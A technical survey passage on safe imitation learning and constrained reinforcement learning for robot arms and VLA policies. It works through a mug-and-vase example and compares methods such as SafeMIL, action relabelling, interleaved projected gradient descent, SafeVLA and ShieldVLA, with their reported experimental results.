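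One recorded action from the mug task is enough to compare these methods. In one of the 100 successful rollouts with a touch, the arm is 5 cm from the vase and the next action moves it 4 cm closer. The engineers' rule requires 2 cm of clearance, so the arm can safely move at most 3 cm closer. Plain behaviour cloning trains the policy to move 4 cm.

### Changing how much each step counts

The simplest change is to make risky recordings count less. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) train a cost model $\hat c(s,a)$, which gives each action a risk score between 0 and 1. The total for a rollout $\tau$ is $C(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)$. They describe three ways to use it:

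- Keep a rollout only if $C(\tau)$ is at or below a threshold.
- Keep every rollout, but multiply its loss by $e^{-C(\tau)/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ makes risky rollouts count less.
- Multiply the loss of each single step by $1-\hat c(s,a)$.

If the cost model scores the 4 cm movement at 0.9, weighting by step reduces its influence to a tenth. That isn't enough here, because the data contains 100 touches and only 20 detours when the vase is in the path, and a trained policy copies each action in proportion to its total weight. The weights of the touches add up to 10, and those of the detours add up to 19 if each scores 0.05. The policy would still move toward the glass 34% of the time, the same as if a filter had missed 10% of the touches and rejected 5% of the detours.

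Weighting whole rollouts can separate them more sharply. Suppose the total cost is 2 for rollouts that touch the vase and 0.5 for detours. The policy then touches the vase 53% of the time with $\beta=1$, but only 0.3% of the time with $\beta=0.2$. A small $\beta$ also magnifies the cost model's mistakes. With $\beta=0.2$, a detour wrongly given a total cost of 1 instead of 0.5 would keep only 8% of its proper weight.

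To train SafeMIL's cost model, people need to identify some unsafe rollouts but don't have to mark the unsafe actions within them. The model learns to give a group of unsafe rollouts a higher average cost than an equally large group of unlabelled ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled rollouts is safe, a group of $K$ contains at least one safe rollout with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. For the mug successes with the vase in the path, $\alpha$ is one in six, so a group of 16 would contain a safe rollout in 95% of cases. Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on simulated robots with 50 unsafe and 200 unlabelled rollouts per task. It was safer than all four alternatives on three tasks with a speed limit, but clearly safer on only one of three navigation tasks.

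The cost model can also learn the wrong difference. If every unsafe example shows a vase in the path and most unlabelled rollouts don't, the presence of the vase is enough to tell them apart, and the weights would suppress the detours along with the touches. The engineers should therefore train it only on rollouts with the vase in the path. (SafeDAgger's selection of states is an extreme form of weighting, in which every state the policy handled alone counts for nothing.)

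Safe recordings can deserve unequal weights too, because a small error does more harm beside the vase than in open air. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure this difference with a method called SCRIM. They freeze a trained policy and train an adversary, a second network that adds small disturbances to the policy's actions to make the task fail. A critic $\bar Q$ learns at the same time, and its score rises from −1 towards 0 as failure becomes more likely. If $a$ is the demonstrated action and $\epsilon$ the largest disturbance allowed, the criticality of a state is

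$$C_\epsilon(s) = \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} \bar Q(s,a+\delta) - \bar Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a detour passes close to the vase, and the score is −0.9 for the demonstrated action but −0.3 for the worst small deviation. The criticality is the difference, 0.6. In open air, the two scores might be −0.9 and −0.88, for a criticality of 0.02. Training then gives more weight to steps with higher criticality, while keeping the average weight at 1.

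On a real arm, these weights raised the success rate of a finetuned $\pi_{0.5}$ from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging up a roll of tape, with 25 attempts per figure. Average success across four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%. The weights did not improve peg insertion, apparently because the original policy was already accurate in the critical states. A cruder rule, which gave more weight to steps where the gripper was close to the object, cut average success in simulation to 2%. This result gives the engineers reason to be wary of weighting steps only by their distance from the vase.

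SCRIM has two drawbacks for the mug arm. First, the adversary learns by making the task fail, which took 50 real rollouts for the cubes and 150 for the tape. With a real vase, those failures would break glass, and Ciftci and colleagues suggest using simulation or logged failures where failures are costly. Second, a higher weight makes the policy copy the recording more exactly, including any unsafe actions in it. The 4 cm movement happens close to the glass, so SCRIM would probably give it more weight. The engineers would have to deal with unsafe actions before using such weights. Weights also can't add a recovery that nobody recorded.

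### Replacing an unsafe action

Relabelling keeps the recorded state but changes the action. If $\mathcal C(s)$ is the set of safe actions in state $s$, the new training target is the projection of the recorded action $a$ onto that set, meaning the safe action closest to it:

$$\Pi_{\mathcal C(s)}(a) = \arg\min_{u\in\mathcal C(s)} \lVert u-a\rVert^2$$

Relabelling shortens the 4 cm movement to 3 cm and leaves actions that were already safe unchanged. Unlike filtering, it keeps all 120 successes in which the vase was in the path.

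However, the new target lies exactly on the boundary of the safe set, and a policy never fits its targets perfectly. A policy that is off by half a centimetre moves either 2.5 cm or 3.5 cm, and squared error penalises both errors equally, although only one breaks the rule. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, measured how often this kind of policy breaks safety limits in a simulated racing car. A policy that imitated the unfiltered expert broke a limit in 55 of 360 episodes. A policy that imitated only actions approved by a safety filter still broke one in 24.

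Requiring 3 cm of clearance in the labels instead of 2 would help with small errors, but the nearest safe action still might not be a useful one. After the 3 cm movement, the arm is 2 cm from the vase, and the nearest safe action to "keep going" is to stop. A dataset full of such corrections teaches the arm to stop in front of the vase instead of going around it. The recording also continues from where the 4 cm movement ended, so it doesn't show what to do after the 3 cm one.

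### Penalising unsafe actions

A penalty leaves the recorded actions alone and adds a cost when the policy's own action is unsafe. If $v$ is the policy's output and $\bar u$ the recorded action, a common form is

$$\tfrac12\lVert v-\bar u\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v-\Pi_{\mathcal C}(v)\rVert^2$$

The penalty is zero for safe actions and grows with the distance to the safe set. For the mug action, $\bar u$ is 4 and the limit is 3, and the loss is smallest at

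$$v = 3 + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

The policy moves 3.5 cm with $\lambda=1$, 3.1 cm with $\lambda=9$ and 3.01 cm with $\lambda=99$, approaching the 3 cm limit but never reaching it. Cao and Borrelli prove more generally that if imitating the recordings would take the policy outside the safe set, no finite penalty weight puts the minimum of the combined loss at the best safe action. The penalty's slope is zero at the boundary, so it can't offset the slope of the imitation loss until the policy is already outside.

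Raising the weight makes the penalty steeper, so large training steps overshoot. In this example the step size has to stay below $2/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.02 for $\lambda=99$, and the policy therefore learns the task more slowly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* reports that penalties in reinforcement learning are similarly sensitive. In a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, training converged best with a low penalty.

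Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, adjust the weight automatically. They add $\alpha\,Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))$ to the behaviour cloning loss, where $Q_c$ is a safety critic, and set

$$\alpha = \frac{\bar\alpha}{\text{mean of } e^{\,Q_c(s_0,a_0)-Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))}}$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is a constant and $a_0$ is the recorded action in state $s_0$. The penalty counts 1.65 times as much if the policy's actions always score 0.5 worse than the recorded ones, and 0.61 times as much if they score 0.5 better. The policy is therefore compared with the recorded behaviour, which is a low standard for the mug arm because it touched the vase in 83% of the successes with the vase in its path. In one simulated navigation task, the policies became gradually less safe as Burnwal and colleagues cut the number of unsafe examples from 50 to 5.

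### Learning the safe set from successes and failures

All these formulas need to know which actions are safe, and for many robots nobody can write the safe set down. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, learn it while they train the policy. One network $f$ predicts the next state, and another estimates the probability $p$ that this state is safe, meaning that the car could still finish from there without breaking a limit. The loss for a policy action $v$ is

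$$\lVert v-\bar u\rVert^2 - \lambda\log p\big(f(s,v)\big)$$

Suppose the estimated probability is 0.2 after the 4 cm movement and 0.9 after the 3 cm movement. With $\lambda=1$, the losses are 1.61 and 1.11, so training favors the shorter movement. With $\lambda=0.5$, they are 0.80 and 1.05, so training favors the unsafe 4 cm movement.

The labels come from DAgger-style laps. Every state in a successful lap counts as safe. A failed lap also contains many safe states from before the mistake, so the software discards any state from a failed lap that lies inside the convex hull of the safe states within a radius $\rho$ of it (the smallest convex shape containing them). It labels the remaining states from failed laps as unsafe.

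This rule can fail badly around a vase. Suppose the safe recordings pass 12 cm to the left and right of its middle, and $\rho$ is 15 cm. The middle of the vase is then within $\rho$ of safe states on both sides, so the software discards the collisions that the network should learn from. A radius below 12 cm prevents this but leaves more safe states wrongly labelled as unsafe. Also, if "success" only means that the mug reached the shelf, every state in the 100 rollouts with a touch counts as safe.

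In simulated racing from camera images, the policy completed 50 laps in a row after about 80 rounds of training, while ordinary DAgger never completed more than ten. The policy's laps took 5.7 seconds on average, compared with the expert's 4.8. Cao and colleagues report large swings in performance during training and recommend stopping at the peak. All test runs began from the same position, so the result is little evidence of how well the policy would perform from other starts.

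### Alternating imitation and safety steps

In their 2026 paper, Cao and Borrelli stop adding the two goals together. Their method, interleaved projected gradient descent, takes one training step to improve imitation and then several that only improve safety:

1. The imitation step changes the network's parameters $\theta$ to bring its actions closer to the recorded ones: $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\nabla J(\theta)$, where $J$ is the squared error and $\eta$ the step size.
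2. For each training state $x_i$, the safety filter finds the safe action $\hat u_i$ closest to what the network would now do.
3. A block of $K_t$ safety steps trains the network towards these targets. Each step is $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla R(\theta)$, with

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert \pi_\theta(x_i)-\hat u_i\rVert^2$$

4. In the "refreshed" version, the filter recomputes the targets before every safety step. In the "fixed" version, they stay the same for the whole block.
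5. The procedure repeats, with longer blocks as training goes on: $K_t=\lceil c\log(t+2)\rceil$ in round $t$, where $c$ is a constant.

Relabelling projects the recorded actions once. This method keeps projecting the policy's own actions, so it corrects whatever errors the policy currently makes.

Suppose the mug policy moves 3 cm, an imitation step takes it a fifth of the way towards the recorded 4 cm, and each safety step halves the excess over 3 cm. The imitation step moves the policy to 3.2 cm, and three safety steps bring it back to 3.1, 3.05 and then 3.025 cm. If this round is repeated, the policy settles at about 3.03 cm. With eight safety steps per round, the remaining excess is below 0.001 cm. Adding safety steps makes the policy safer without changing the imitation step, whereas a larger penalty weight slows both imitation and safety training.

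The blocks can grow slowly because each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error. If each step halves the error, $\log_2(t+2)$ steps reduce it to $1/(t+2)$ of its initial size, and this fraction tends to zero as $t$ grows.

### Why fixed targets can stall

The example above considers a single action, but a network uses the same parameters for every image. Suppose it can't tell two images apart and outputs the same movement $v$ for both. In one image the vase is 5 cm away, so the limit is 3 cm. In the other there is no vase and any movement is safe. Currently $v$ is 4 cm.

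The filter sets the targets to 3 cm for the first image and 4 cm for the second, where nothing needs correcting. With fixed targets, the safety steps minimise $(v-3)^2+(v-4)^2$ and end at 3.5 cm. The arm still comes too close to the glass, and more steps don't help because the network can't meet both targets.

With refreshed targets, the filter checks the policy's movement again when it reaches 3.5 cm. The target beside the vase is still 3 cm, but the target in the open is now 3.5 cm, because that movement is also safe there. Neither target is above 3.5 cm, so the policy continues down to 3 cm. The arm then moves less in the open than it needs to. Cao and Borrelli prove that this unwanted drift is at most proportional to the original violation.

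Their proof requires each safety step to move the outputs mostly in the direction of the safe set. They measure the deviation with $\kappa_S$, which is at least the square root of the share of the squared change that falls on states needing no correction. In the example that share is one half, so $\kappa_S$ is about 0.71. The imitation step has a similar number, $\kappa$. If $\kappa_S$ stays below 1, the refreshed steps eventually make the policy safe on every training state. The proof that the policy also stays reasonably close to the best safe imitation requires $\kappa+\kappa_S<1$.

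One test of the method used a small control problem where these conditions are realistic. A simulated object had to approach a limit without crossing it, and about 70% of the training states needed a correction. With interleaving, 0 to 1% of test runs crossed the limit after at most 3,800 training steps. With penalties, after 4,000 steps, the rates were 49%, 10% and 1% for penalty weights of 10, 100 and 1,000, respectively.

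### What happened in the racing test

The racing experiment is closer to a real robot. An expert program drove a simulated car around an L-shaped track and supplied labels over 300 rounds of DAgger. The safety filter checked 57 actions around the proposed one and picked the closest that still left the car able to brake and steer back to the centre. The final policies drove without the filter, from 120 starting positions per training run.

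| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 26% | 5.171 |
| Expert with the filter running | 0% | 5.219 |
| Behaviour cloning | 15% | 5.144 |
| Behaviour cloning of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Penalty, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Penalty, weight 10, as many filter calls as interleaving | 5.7% | 5.192 |
| Interleaving, weight 10, fixed targets | 6.1% | 5.142 |
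| Interleaving, weight 10, refreshed targets | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Interleaving with refreshed targets had about a sixth as many violations as the penalty method at its best weight, with nearly the same lap time. Interleaving needs a large enough weight, which in this experiment scales the size of the safety steps. At weights of 1 and below, interleaving had violations in 13% of episodes, compared with 9% for the penalty, but at weights of 10 and 100 combined, interleaving had violations in only 1.2%. The growing schedule mattered less than the theory suggests, since a constant seven safety steps gave violations in 2.5% of episodes. Interleaving and the penalty also used different optimisers for the safety loss, which may explain part of the gap between them.

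Cao and Borrelli acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this result. The filter changed the action in only 6 to 7.5% of the states in the safety steps. Because the network shares its parameters across states, 88 to 95% of the squared change fell on states that needed no correction. This makes $\kappa_S$ at least 0.94, and the condition for staying close to the best safe imitation fails. The proof also assumes that the set of actions the filter accepts is convex, which it isn't.

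Interleaving probably reduces violations by changing the training data. One experiment separated the effect of the data from that of the training method by using plain behaviour cloning to train new policies on the final DAgger datasets from runs with interleaving. Those policies had violations in 3.6% of episodes, almost as few as the 2.5% of the interleaved policies that had collected the data. Policies trained the same way on datasets from ordinary DAgger runs had violations in 31% of episodes.

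The safety steps change how the car drives while it collects data. A more cautious car reaches different states, the expert labels those states, and a policy trained to imitate the labels drives more safely. The evidence is limited because each comparison used only three training runs and retraining itself adds a lot of variation. Retraining on ordinary data raised the violation rate from 15% to 31%. Nobody retrained on the data from the penalty runs, which might have worked just as well.

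Interleaving may therefore do much less for the mug arm, with a fixed set of 700 successes, than it did for the car. The engineers would need further rounds of collection, with an expert to label the new states. Those rounds are themselves dangerous, since before round 90 nearly every test episode without the filter ended in a violation, whichever method the researchers used.

### Recording recoveries near danger

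Instead of changing the training, engineers can change what the demonstrator experiences. MPC-SafeGIL, a method by Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, pushes the robot towards danger during a demonstration and records how the expert responds:

1. The expert chooses an action $\pi^*(x)$ in state $x$.
2. The software simulates several hundred random control sequences and keeps those that stay furthest from a collision. Averaging them gives a safe direction $w^*$.
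3. It sets a disturbance $d^*$ in the opposite direction. The size $\bar d$ is random, up to a fixed maximum, and "sign" is 1 for a positive $w^*$ and −1 for a negative one:

$$d^* = -\bar d\,\operatorname{sign}(w^*)$$

4. The robot executes $\pi^*(x)+d^*(x)$, but the software records $\pi^*(x)$.

Suppose a robot arm carrying a mug is 5 cm from a glass vase. The operator steers it 1 cm away, but a disturbance pushes it 2 cm closer, so the arm ends up 4 cm from the vase. The operator then steers away harder. The recording contains both of the operator's movements away from the vase but not the disturbance, so the movement towards the vase never becomes a training target.

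For a simulated four-legged robot crossing a field of obstacles, pushes towards danger reduced collisions compared with behaviour cloning, while random disturbances brought no improvement. The policies collided in 37% of runs when the pushes could reach 30% of the control range, and in 19% when they could reach 70%. Pushes that are too strong can put the robot in situations where no action helps, and a policy learns nothing useful from those recordings.

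On a simulated racing car, policies trained this way collided less often without a run-time filter than behaviour-cloned policies did with one. Qiu and colleagues also flew a small quadrotor between real obstacles. It completed 9 of 12 flights with a policy trained this way and 3 of 12 with a behaviour-cloned policy. The cloned policy sometimes backed away from an obstacle and kept going backwards, because its training data contained hardly any examples of flying backwards.

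All the demonstrations came from expert programs in simulation, where collisions do no damage. With a real robot, a human operator with a half-second reaction time might not be able to stop it from hitting a vase it is being steered toward. Engineers could use a simulator or a soft dummy instead and keep the disturbances small. The experts also have to perform well when off course. In the racing task, DAgger did worse than behaviour cloning because the expert program gave poor advice away from its usual line.

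### Asking the filter about states nobody visited

A safety filter that can compute an answer for any state doesn't need the robot to go there. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* uses this for teams of robots that learn behind a filter and later run without it. The filter prevents collisions during training, so the recordings contain almost no states close to one, and the policy doesn't learn what to do there. The paper's remedy, off-support safety-filter distillation, makes up those states:

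1. The software places virtual robots close to obstacles, walls or each other, moving towards them. It mixes these scenes with recorded states and slightly altered versions of them.
2. A simple controller $u^{\text{ref}}$ proposes an action towards the goal.
3. The filter $\Pi_x$ corrects the proposal if necessary.
4. The policy trains to output the corrected action:

$$L = \mathbb E_x\,\big\lVert \pi(x)-\Pi_x(u^{\text{ref}}(x))\big\rVert^2$$

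For the mug arm, the software would place a virtual arm 5 cm from the vase and have the simple controller output the 4 cm movement, which the filter would shorten to 3 cm. The software could then repeat this at 3, 2 and 1 cm from the vase, distances at which even the filtered demonstrations have no data. The robots in the study received positions and distances, which software can calculate for any invented scene. A policy that works from cameras would also need a realistic image of each scene.

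The paper derives a safety guarantee from how well the policy imitates the filter. The filter uses a control barrier function, a rule that limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. If $h$ is the distance to the vase minus the required 2 cm, the approach speed must not exceed $\alpha h$. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, the limit is 3 cm/s at a distance of 5 cm. Suppose the policy never exceeds the limit by more than 1.5 cm/s. When the arm is 0.5 cm from the vase, $h$ is −1.5 cm and the rule requires the arm to retreat at 1.5 cm/s or faster. The policy can then let the arm stand still but can't move it closer, so errors don't accumulate, however long the rollout lasts.

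A policy usually has no such strict maximum error, so the paper also limits the probability of a collision at each step:

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \frac{K\,\mathbb E[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}$$

Here $\nu$ is the excess speed, $\rho$ is the required clearance, and $K$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a kind of state and how often the invented scenes include it. If the average of $\nu^2$ is 0.01 and $K$ is 4, the limit is 1% per step. Over 100 steps, the limit adds up to 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If the invented scenes leave out a situation that the policy gets into, $K$ is infinite. The formula also assumes that robots can change speed instantly, and for robots with momentum the paper relies on tests.

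In those tests, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without a filter. In the hardest setting, a standard reinforcement learning method trained with the filter collided in 98.3% of episodes once it was removed, and adding the distillation loss reduced this to zero. With 16 robots instead of the three used in training, every episode ended in a collision without distillation, compared with 2 to 13% with it. Policies given the positions of everything in the scene did worse than those with local sensing, colliding in 7 to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. On real quadrotors, 17 of 18 flights reached every goal without contact.

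### When the safety model is wrong

Most of these experiments used filters with exact positions and a known model of the robot. A filter for the mug arm has to work from camera images, and latent filters can rate a dangerous action as safe when their world model predicts the wrong outcome. During training, the policy can learn this error. If the safety model places the vase 1 cm further away than it is, relabelling keeps the 4 cm movement unchanged as a safe example. The engineers can replace a faulty filter on the robot, but they have to retrain a policy that learned from it to remove the error.

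An overly cautious safety model can also harm the policy. If it rejects every movement within 10 cm of the vase, the nearest "safe" action is often to stay put, and the policy learns to stop where a person would have gone around the vase.

The methods differ in how much they expose a policy to these errors. Dropping or weighting recordings can only choose among actions that someone recorded. Relabelling asks the safety model about each recorded action once. A penalty is riskier, because training searches for whatever action the model scores well, including actions that score well by mistake. Suppose the learned safe set from the racing study guided the mug arm, with $\lambda=1$, and its training data contained no collisions with the elbow:

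| Action | Squared difference from the recording | Estimated probability of being safe | Loss | Really safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded 4 cm movement | 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 | no |
| 3 cm movement | 1 | 0.90 | 1.11 | yes |
| Similar movement that swings the elbow into the vase | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.35 | no |

The policy would learn to hit the vase with its elbow. The imitation loss offers some protection because it penalizes unusual actions, but a small change of posture adds little to the loss. Penalizing the distance to the safe set is somewhat less vulnerable to this problem than penalizing the logarithm of a probability, because the distance penalty falls to zero once the model classifies an action as safe, while the logarithm still rewards a higher score.

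Improving the safety model's average accuracy doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) argues that a model is safe to optimise against only if it never ranks the worse of two policies above the better one. A safety model could be right about 99% of recorded actions and still rank the policy that uses its elbow above the one that goes around.

The safety model's errors may also be largest for the actions where training relies on it most. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a bag-handling task in which the safety critic learns mainly from the actions of its own safety policy. That policy might never grasp the bag, leaving the critic with hardly any data on dragging it across a table, as a task policy might. If the mug arm's critic had learned only from retreats, its estimate for the 4 cm movement would be a guess. Before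 using the critic in a loss, the engineers should also train it on movements towards the shelf, including some that end in contact with a dummy vase.

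## Finetuning by reinforcement learning with a safety cost

Imitation with a safety term copies actions from a demonstrator or a safety filter, so the policy is unlikely to find a route around the vase that neither has shown it. Reinforcement learning can find new routes. To discourage routes that touch the vase, engineers can record a safety cost separately from the reward and limit that cost. The limit changes what the policy learns but does not block unsafe actions during training, so most of this work happens in simulators.

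### A budget and a price

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in one rollout and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total safety cost. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le b$$

where $b$ is the budget. If each step that breaks the 2 cm clearance rule costs 1, a budget of 2 allows an average of two such steps per rollout.

The usual way to enforce the budget is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which works as a price for each unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates. One improves the policy on $J_r - \lambda J_c$. The other adjusts the price:

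$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - b)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose squeezing past the vase brings 0.5 more reward than the policy's average action, and 1 more unit of cost. With a budget of 2, a starting price of 0.001 and $\alpha = 0.035$, four updates might look like this:

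| Update | Average cost | New price | Net advantage of squeezing past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.56 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.63 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.61 | −0.11 |

From the second update on, training discourages the squeeze. With a fixed penalty, the engineers would have had to guess its weight, and a weight of 0.4 would have been too low.

The multiplier on the safety cost can also overshoot. If the average cost stays at 1.5, the multiplier drops below 0.5 after seven more updates, the policy again scores higher by squeezing past the vase, and the cost rises. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of oscillation a serious issue. A common remedy, the PID multiplier, also responds to the current excess cost and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating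 disturbances and compensating for them, but its experiments are all in simulation.

A single Lagrange multiplier also gives the safety cost the same weight everywhere, in open air as well as beside the glass. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a network to set a multiplier for each state. The paper warns that such a network can set the multiplier too high in safe states near a hazard, and can lose what it learned about hazards that the policy has stopped visiting. It adds a stabilising term to counter both problems. *EigenSafe* (2025) reports that a single multiplier was enough in practice, because it grew large enough during training to enforce the constraint.

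### What an average budget permits

A policy that breaks the clearance rule for two steps in every rollout meets a budget of 2. A policy that follows the rule in 98 of 100 rollouts but spends 100 steps pushing against the vase in each of the other two also meets the budget, because it averages the same two steps per rollout.

Assigning a cost of 1,000 units to each broken vase reduces the number the budget allows to one in every 500 rollouts, but the price update works badly with such rare events. Suppose vases break at that rate and the engineers estimate the average cost from batches of 32 rollouts. About 94% of batches contain no broken vase, and if nothing else adds to the cost, each of these lowers the price by 0.07. A batch with one broken vase has an average cost of 31, which raises the price by about 1. By the time the next vase breaks, around 16 batches later, the price is back near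 zero.

### SafeVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied the multiplier to a VLA that controls a mobile robot with an arm. In simulated homes, the robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. To provoke unsafe behaviour, the researchers used 150,000 generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 3D objects, and they defined five hazards:

- corners, where the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly
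- blind spots, where it hits something it saw earlier but no longer has in view
- fragile collections, where it damages delicate objects near its target
- critical points, where it knocks down something precarious, such as a knife at the edge of a table
- dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove, which it must not touch

Software detects each violation and assigns it a cost of 1, so bumping into a wall in a corner has the same cost as knocking over a glass. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs because severity depends on the setting, and they leave weighting to future work.

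The budget was 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a method that finetunes the same starting policy by reinforcement learning for task success alone. Each cell in this table gives the success rate and the average cost per episode:

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82%, 12.4 | 75%, 4.8 | 87%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91%, 7.1 | 92%, 7.5 | 93%, 0.4 |
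| Find and pick up | 61%, 43.4 | 45%, 18.2 | 64%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 84% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was about 3 percentage points higher on average. But a budget of 20% of a careless policy's cost can still allow many violations. On the hardest task the budget was about 8.7, so SafeVLA's policy stayed within it with eight violations per attempt.

Most of SafeVLA's improvement over FLaRe came from corners and blind spots, which made up 96% of FLaRe's cost. Violations involving fragile collections and critical points together fell from 0.47 to 0.08 per episode, while contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065. These numbers are small and the rise may be due to chance, but a budget on the total cost allows one hazard to increase if the others fall enough. The general formulation allows a separate budget for each hazard, but SafeVLA's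 training adds the five costs together. The engineers in the mug example would want a separate budget for contact with glass.

In this case, limiting the average cost did not leave a few rollouts with very high costs. In the researchers' comparison of test rollouts, no SafeVLA rollout had a cost above 10, and its highest cost was one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's highest. When the task was practically impossible, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, whose policy kept colliding with things.

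Training in less varied scenes, which were single rooms without the hazards, raised the policy's safety cost on the navigation task from 1.9 to 5.0 and lowered its success rate from 87% to 65%. Using a PID multiplier slightly reduced the safety cost of navigation, from 1.9 to 1.6, but raised that of picking up objects from 0.4 to 2.3.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a trained policy on a physical two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles while picking up an object, but they report no success or collision rates. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective, with no mechanism that enforces a boundary when the robot acts.

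### ShieldVLA

With a multiplier, a large enough reward can always outweigh the cost. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, prevent this by never adding the two together. They train a reachability critic $Q$, which estimates the worst safety margin still to come, alongside the policy. The critic then determines what the policy learns from each image $o$:

$$L = \zeta\,L_{\text{reward}} - \beta\,(1-\zeta)\,Q(o,\bar a)$$

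Here $\bar a$ is the policy's average action, and $\zeta$ is 1 if the critic's score $Q(o,\bar a)$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. When $\zeta$ is 1, the action is rated safe and training uses only the task reward. When $\zeta$ is 0, training drops the reward and shifts the action to raise the critic's score. The weight $\beta$ rises and falls with the amount by which the safety cost exceeds its limit, like a multiplier, but it affects only the states where $\zeta$ is 0.

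While the glass vase is 30 cm away, the mug arm should only make progress toward the shelf, but once it is 4 cm from the vase and moving toward it, it should only avoid a collision. FARL splits these two jobs between a task policy and a recovery policy, while ShieldVLA trains one policy to do both and then runs it without a filter.

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in five simulated environments. They counted a run as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violations.

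| Task | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car avoiding obstacles | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot, cluttered arena | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

The average gain in safe success is 13 percentage points, as the paper reports. The paper also reports a 57% lower safety cost, but these results give 47% as the average of the five reductions, or 55% as the reduction in total cost. The improvement is substantial either way, but on the arm task, which is the closest to the mug arm's task, more than half of the attempts still failed or broke a rule.

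One experiment on the wheeled robot tested the gate separately from the critic. Replacing the gate with an ordinary penalty with a multiplier, while keeping the same critic, lowered safe success from 54% to 33% and raised the cost from 6.9 to 7.8. The gate therefore helped the robot finish its task much more than it reduced the total cost.

### Can a model's score replace a cost label?

The critic needs a safety margin for every image, and ShieldVLA gets it from a vision-language model. For the wheeled robot, the model answers five questions about each image with a number from 0 to 1: how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading for it, whether they are touching, how much of it is hidden, and how little room is left to manoeuvre. The weights are 5, 4, 5, 2 and 3. Software adds up the weighted answers to get a severity $\rho$, and converts it into a margin:

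$$\hat\ell = -(a\rho + b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that come from fitting the severities to one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The method still needs safety labels, but far fewer.

The scores do a poor job of separating unsafe images from safe ones when each image is judged alone. A standard measure is the chance that an unsafe image scores as more dangerous than a safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The model that Tayal and Nambi used reached 0.55 on household navigation and 0.51 on the wheeled robot, where two more questions proposed by a larger model raised it to 0.61. Both tests are harsh. In the household test, every image inherits the label of its whole episode, so a harmless moment before a collision counts as unsafe. The wheeled-robot test used 160 images, with an emphasis on difficult ones close to an obstacle.

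The quality of the scorer made little difference to the policy. A smaller model, which scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on the wheeled robot, produced a policy with 56% safe success and a cost of 7.6, compared with 54% and 6.9 for the policy trained with the better model. Perhaps the critic averages out much of the noise in the scores over many images. It is also possible that much of the benefit comes from the gate and the episode labels, in which case the results are weak evidence of how reliable the scores are.

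Another experiment replaced the scores with a plain collision signal from the simulator:

| Task | Safe success, collision signal | Safe success, model's scores | Cost, collision signal | Cost, model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 31% | 54% | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| Household navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Household fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Arm reaching | 25% | 45% | 1.2 | 3.5 |

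On the arm, the collision signal reduced the safety cost by two thirds, but the robot also had far fewer safe successes. Tayal and Nambi explain that a signal that changes only at contact makes the gate intervene too early, so the robot gets less done.

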